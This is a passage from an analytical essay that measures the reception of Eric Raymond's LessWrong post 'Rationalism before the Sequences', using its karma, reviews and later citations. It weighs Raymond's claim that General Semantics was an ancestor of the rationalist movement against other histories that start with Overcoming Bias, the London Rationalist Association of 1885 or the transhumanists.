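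The essay has far more karma than anything else on its subject. It had 596 points in May 2025 and 606 in May 2026, and was still at 606 on 24 November 2026. By comparison, the posts just outside the top fifty of 2021 by karma had about 190 points in May 2025.

| Post on LessWrong's General Semantics page | Karma, 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Raymond, "Rationalism before the Sequences" | 606 |
| Scott Alexander, "Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great" | 256 |
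| Demski's post of December 2020 on Korzybski | 68 |
| Kennaway, "Consciousness of abstraction" | 28 |
| The eleven other posts, added together | 322 |

Demski and Kennaway had explained Korzybski's ideas in more detail than Raymond did, but their posts earned a fraction of the points, so the gap does not mean that LessWrong had become keen on General Semantics. Raymond told readers where their own community came from, a subject with a much larger audience there. Moderators had also put his essay on the front page and curated it, and many more people see such posts. Some readers had admired him for years. One commenter announced a strong upvote and thanked Raymond for his earlier writing, including the hackers' dictionary.

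### What the reviewers valued

Both reviews under *Rationalism before the Sequences* are favourable, and neither mentions General Semantics. A Ray (Alex, according to *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*) called the essay personally meaningful but said he had little to add about the history. He valued Raymond's list of sources more, calling it "a treasure trove". He wrote that LessWrong's posts link heavily to one another and to other blogs, but seldom to books or to essays from before the internet. He had started or skimmed at least a dozen of the 26 works, still returned to the list when he wanted an older book to read, and wished the site had more like it.

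Ray's review is good evidence that the essay was useful, because he describes what he did after reading it. The review doesn't bear on the continuity claim, since a list of unrelated old books might have been just as useful to him. The organiser gave the review an honourable mention for pointing out the value of good bibliographies, and mentioned the same point when awarding Raymond's prize.

The other reviewer liked the essay for reinforcing a general view of intellectual progress. The reviewer wrote that Francis Bacon gets the credit for a great step in scientific method, but that he was building on ideas that had themselves built on earlier ones. LessWrong-style rationality likewise rests on many things, "and not just probability theory". The reviewer hoped the essay would cure readers of the Sequences of the bad habit of thinking "we are the only sane people". In the reviewer's view,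 rationalists might be saner than most, but they had ancestors outside the movement and probably living relatives they did not know about.

That lesson is sensible, but it hardly depends on the details of Raymond's history, since every intellectual movement has ancestors. The reviewer could have drawn it from an essay that traced LessWrong to Bacon, or to the eighteenth-century rationalism that one commenter had learned from his parents. The continuity claim is riskier because it names a particular ancestor, and the reviewer did not discuss whether it is the right one.

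A stronger statement about Korzybski appeared in a review of a different post. Zack Davis's "Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception" argues that people mislead others when they draw a category's boundaries to suit their wishes rather than the facts. In his review, a member called iceman wrote that the parts of the Sequences that were still valuable were mainly those that build on General Semantics and concentrate on map and territory, which he called timeless. He did not recommend most of the rest. He thought Yudkowsky had been too ready to believe findings from the social sciences and had mistaken quirks of his own mind for facts about people in general. He also thought the community had largely stopped applying the map-and-territory part to itself, and that Davis's posts were a return to it.

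Raymond had praised both what Yudkowsky took from General Semantics and what he added to it, but iceman valued what he took above most of what he added. But iceman assumed that Yudkowsky's ideas descended from Korzybski's and offered no evidence for it. He also wrote more than a year and a half after Raymond's essay and may have got the idea from Raymond, directly or through other members, so his review can't count as independent support. The organiser paid iceman $50 for setting out his reasoning. Davis's post came 75th.

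The organiser wanted reviews that did more than express thanks. *The 2021 Review Phase* asks for new facts, rebuttals of a post's key arguments, specific examples of how a post has helped someone, and advice on improving it. The organiser also hoped that all of the top ten or twenty posts would get a significant critical analysis. By 23 January 2023 the site had awarded $4,425 for reviews, usually $50 to $200 each, and was offering $500 or more for a thorough review of a post that had done well in the early voting.

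Some reviewers did check claims in this way. In "Core Pathways of Aging", John Wentworth wrote that drugs that kill senescent cells (damaged cells that have stopped dividing) soon lose their effect when treatment ends. A reviewer found a published report that a single short course had eased the effects of leg radiation for at least seven months. The reviewer suggested another reason the cells might come back, Wentworth replied, and the reviewer received $200.

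Nobody did the same for Raymond's essay, although parts of it could be checked. A reviewer could have tested what Raymond says about the importance of General Semantics by asking LessWrong's older members what they had read on clear thinking before 2006, without first showing them his four headings, and counting how many named Korzybski, Hayakawa or Johnson. The delay built into the review helps readers judge a forecast, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like", which came three places below Raymond's essay, because they can compare it with what happens next. The delay could not replace a survey, because nobody could learn from two more years of events what people like Raymond had been reading in 1975.

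## The essay in later accounts of the movement's history

A few later writers on LessWrong have cited Raymond's essay when explaining where the movement came from, as we would expect if it had changed how rationalists tell their own history. The page for *Rationalism before the Sequences* lists nine posts and comments that link to it, the latest from November 2025. That is few for an essay with about 600 karma, and two of the nine only announce the results and prizes of the 2021 Review.

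### What the links are for

Another two came from Ben Pace, who had helped Raymond with the essay. Less than two weeks after it appeared, Pace (2021), in *"Taking your environment as object" vs "Being subject to your environment"*, described the skill of stepping back from one's surroundings and seeing them as a stranger would. People can do this by leaving a place, imagining a visitor from another civilisation, or taking a break. Pace had read Heinlein and Dostoyevsky on a two-week holiday away from screens, and was looking forward to "Gulf", which Raymond's essay had recommended. This is the post's only mention of Raymond. One of the reviewers of Raymond's essay also later took a reading tip from the essay.

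Pace linked to Raymond's essay a second time in 2025. *10 Types of LessWrong Post* (Pace, 2025) sorts the forum's writing into kinds such as book reviews, one-off stories and disagreements with Yudkowsky. Pace gives two examples of the seventh kind, the "Post about the Rationalists". One is Raymond's essay, which Pace includes for its account of the community's past. The other is *The Rationalists of the 1950s (and before) also called themselves "Rationalists"* (Evans, 2021), about a British association of that name. Four and a half years on, then, Raymond's essay was still one of the first that came to mind for someone who knew the forum well, though Pace was more likely than most to remember it.

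Of the other five links, one is in a comment from the day after the essay came out, and another is in a November 2025 comment on Mateusz Bagiński's short posts. A third is in the announcement of a July 2023 meetup for readers of LessWrong and of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. The organisers listed "the prehistory of rationalism" and slippery slopes as topics. "Prehistory" is Raymond's word for his subject.

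The last two links come from people answering questions about the movement's forerunners. lsusr and Ravid (2023) opened a dialogue on what the next level of rationality might be by asking what had come before Yudkowsky. Ravid named the skeptics, admirers of Carl Sagan and Richard Feynman, who he thought had looked for errors almost entirely in other people until Yudkowsky turned the search inward. lsusr thought it had all started with Socrates. A commenter who searched the page for "korz" and found no mention of Korzybski wrote that he was basically "rationality from 100 years ago", that most of his ideas had already reached readers through his students' students, and that he features in Raymond's essay.

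The reply was that a full history would of course have included Korzybski, but the dialogue had been about the skeptics, and he had not had much influence on them. According to the same reply, one difference between Yudkowsky's rationality and the skeptics' was that Yudkowsky had integrated Korzybski's ideas into his.

This exchange comes closest to showing someone revise their history because of the essay, though the person replying seems to have already known about Korzybski and left him out. The reply also weakens part of the commenter's case. The commenter had listed birth dates from Korzybski (1879) through Feynman (1918) and Sagan (1934) to Yudkowsky (1979), counting the generations between them. If Korzybski hardly influenced the skeptics, his ideas did not reach Yudkowsky through that line and must have come by the route already described, through Hayakawa and the science-fiction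 writers.

In May 2024 a member asked whether there had been any ancient rationalists. People suggested Aristotle, the Chinese philosopher Xunzi, Francis Bacon and the poet Paul Valéry. One answer named Korzybski as the closest match to present-day rationality and referred the reader to Raymond's essay for the sources in between. Its writer remarked on the hundred years between Korzybski and Yudkowsky, as a commenter had the previous December, so one person may have written both comments. The answer used the essay as further reading for a claim that did not depend on it, since in 2019 Sempere had already called General Semantics the previous rationality movement.

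The essay also did not start much new work on Korzybski. In November 2026 LessWrong's page on General Semantics was still just a list of posts with no article above it, and Raymond's essay was at the top of the list. At least six of the other posts are newer than his, and none has Korzybski in its title. Two of them discuss the Chinese Room, a thought experiment about whether a machine can understand language, and another offers a definition of Santa Claus.

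### Histories that begin with a blog

Full histories of the movement usually start in 2006, with Overcoming Bias. Five months after Raymond's essay, Aspden (2021) wrote *A Potted History of Modern Rationalism* from memory, for newcomers who did not know where the movement had come from. In his account, Hanson and Yudkowsky wanted to overcome cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman had described. He says the movement was founded on comparing broken human reasoning with "what real reasoning might look like". He mentions neither Korzybski nor Raymond.

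Aspden had followed the writings closely but knew none of the people, and he got at least one thing wrong. He described effective altruism, the movement to find the charitable work that does the most good, as partly Yudkowsky's scheme to raise money. A commenter objected, and Aspden marked the paragraph as disputed. While defending it, he said that "there's not much in the Sequences that's actually new". So he assumed the ideas had older sources but did not think a short history needed to name them.

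A longer history, written for effective altruists by someone who had read Yudkowsky since Overcoming Bias, also starts with the Sequences. It connects them to the psychology of the late 2000s, when experiments seemed to show that people walked more slowly after reading words like "Florida". Many such findings later failed to replicate. The writer says that philosophers and moralists have warned against some of the remaining biases for thousands of years, but does not name General Semantics among these forerunners. The writer still recommends three parts of the Sequences, including "A Human's Guide to Words", which is about language, the subject on which Yudkowsky said Korzybski had influenced him.

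In *Rat Traps*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Han (2024) asks whether rationalist blogging has gone stale. Han writes that its origin is "commonly traced back" to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, which suggests that this was still the usual account three years after Raymond's essay. Han also complains that rationalists all draw on the same few books and names six, including James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* and Keith Johnstone's *Impro*. None of the six is on Raymond's list.

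Reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in high school, "an indelible conversion experience", prepared Han for the Sequences. The book is starred on Raymond's list but belongs to none of his four traditions. Han's experience therefore supports Raymond's general idea that certain books made people ready for Yudkowsky, but not his case for General Semantics in particular.

| Account | Where it begins | Names General Semantics or Korzybski? | Cites Raymond? |
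|---|---|---|---|
| Aspden, 2021 | Overcoming Bias | No | No |
| Evans, 2021 | London, 1885 | No | No |
| lsusr and Ravid, 2023 | Socrates, or the skeptics | Only in the comments | Only in the comments |
| Han, 2024 | Overcoming Bias | No | No |

The last column doesn't show who had read Raymond, since any of these writers may have read him and found no use for him. Han was tracing a genre of blogs and had little reason to cover anything earlier. Pace's post about environments links to Raymond's essay but takes no history from it, so a link doesn't mean a writer adopted his history either. The citation counts show that Raymond's version did not become the standard one, but they can't show how many people now privately think of Korzybski as an ancestor.

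Raymond's essay is also compatible with histories that date the rationalist community's formation to 2006, because he describes what some of its members had read by then.

### The Rationalists of 1885

The post that Pace paired with Raymond's describes different forerunners. Evans came across the Rationalist Association, which began in London in 1885, while reading a biography of the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. The association published Darwin, Bertrand Russell, H. G. Wells and Karl Popper, mostly on science and atheism. Its membership peaked in 1959 at more than 5,000, with Russell as president. Evans reproduces covers from 1896 to 1971 and quotes some of the articles.

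Haldane's "The Limitations of Rationalism" (1947) could almost pass for a LessWrong post. In it he writes that his own reasoning power is limited, and he uses arithmetic as an example. Any educated person can factor 35, he could factor 11,009, and nobody could factor a twenty-digit number with large factors. He expected mechanical aids to become as important to reasoning as microscopes were to the senses, though he thought they too would have limits.

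These people are evidence against Raymond's account of the word "rationalist". He applies it to himself and people like him only in retrospect. He says that those who knew formal philosophy tended not to use it at the time, because to a philosopher a rationalist is someone who trusts pure deduction over observation. Raymond specifically avoided the word and did not think he was alone. But Russell almost certainly knew the philosophers' meaning, since he wrote *History of Western Philosophy*, which is on Raymond's own reading list. He still presided over thousands of people who called themselves Rationalists, so knowing philosophy did not generally put people off the word.

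Raymond may still be right about himself and the Americans he knew. The London association used "rationalist" as the opposite of "religious" or "superstitious", and someone who used it that way had little reason to worry about being mistaken for a follower of Descartes. But people do confuse the two meanings. Timelines' *Timeline of the rationalist movement* defines rationalism as relying on deduction instead of the senses, then covers the ancient Greeks, Descartes, the Rationalist Association and Yudkowsky. Raymond thinks Yudkowsky's followers are properly called "skeptical empiricists", which would put them on the opposite side from Descartes. A commenter under his essay shared the worry and asked people to say "rationality" instead of "rationalism".

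Evans does not claim that today's community descends from the association, and a shared name is weak evidence that it does. He had not heard of the association before he read the biography, and he calls his research "quick and shallow". A reviewer in the 2021 Review found the post "an interesting bag of facts" and asked whether Evans was arguing that today's community came from those earlier groups. The evidence for Korzybski's influence is stronger, because Yudkowsky has said which of Korzybski's popularizers he read as a child. Haldane's article is a reason to be careful about inferring influence from resemblance, since it anticipates LessWrong's interest in the limits of human reasoning but nobody has shown that it influenced anyone there.

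Readers of Evans's post disagreed about how close the resemblance was. One pointed out that religion was no longer a central topic on LessWrong. Another answered that the forum had been strongly atheist at the start, and that further discussion of religion later came to feel pointless. Evans said he had claimed only an overlap, and he suspected that Haldane had cared less about rationality as such than about science and the standing of scientists. Another commenter was troubled by George Bernard Shaw, also one of the association's authors, who toured the Soviet Union in 1931 and dismissed reports of famine as rumours. The commenter wondered whether a philosophy like Shaw's could lead people who hold it today into errors as bad.

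### The transhumanists

A more serious alternative to Raymond's account starts with the transhumanists of the 1990s. The best-known group, the Extropians, followed principles written by the philosopher Max More. They expected great advances in computing and medicine, hoped to live indefinitely, and valued rational thinking. Yudkowsky was on transhumanist mailing lists before Overcoming Bias existed. The reader who recommended transhumanist books under Raymond's essay mentioned a later split from the Extropians, between concern with the risks of AI and interest in nanotechnology. The reader said the split could be seen as an argument over whether AI would produce nanotechnology or nanotechnology would produce AI.

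Raymond deliberately leaves out transhumanism because nobody could act on it in his youth. That is a fair reason in a memoir of the 1970s, but a much weaker one in a history of Yudkowsky, who was born in 1979 and grew up when transhumanists had organisations and mailing lists he could join.

The transhumanist account also explains why a movement about clear thinking has been so occupied with artificial intelligence, which General Semantics cannot explain. According to Aspden, Yudkowsky studied ideal reasoning because he hoped to create a machine capable of it. Korzybski wanted to retrain human beings and had no such machine in mind. But Yudkowsky's ambition does not explain why he wrote so much about words, or why he borrowed the map-and-territory metaphor to do it. He has named his source for that part of the Sequences himself.
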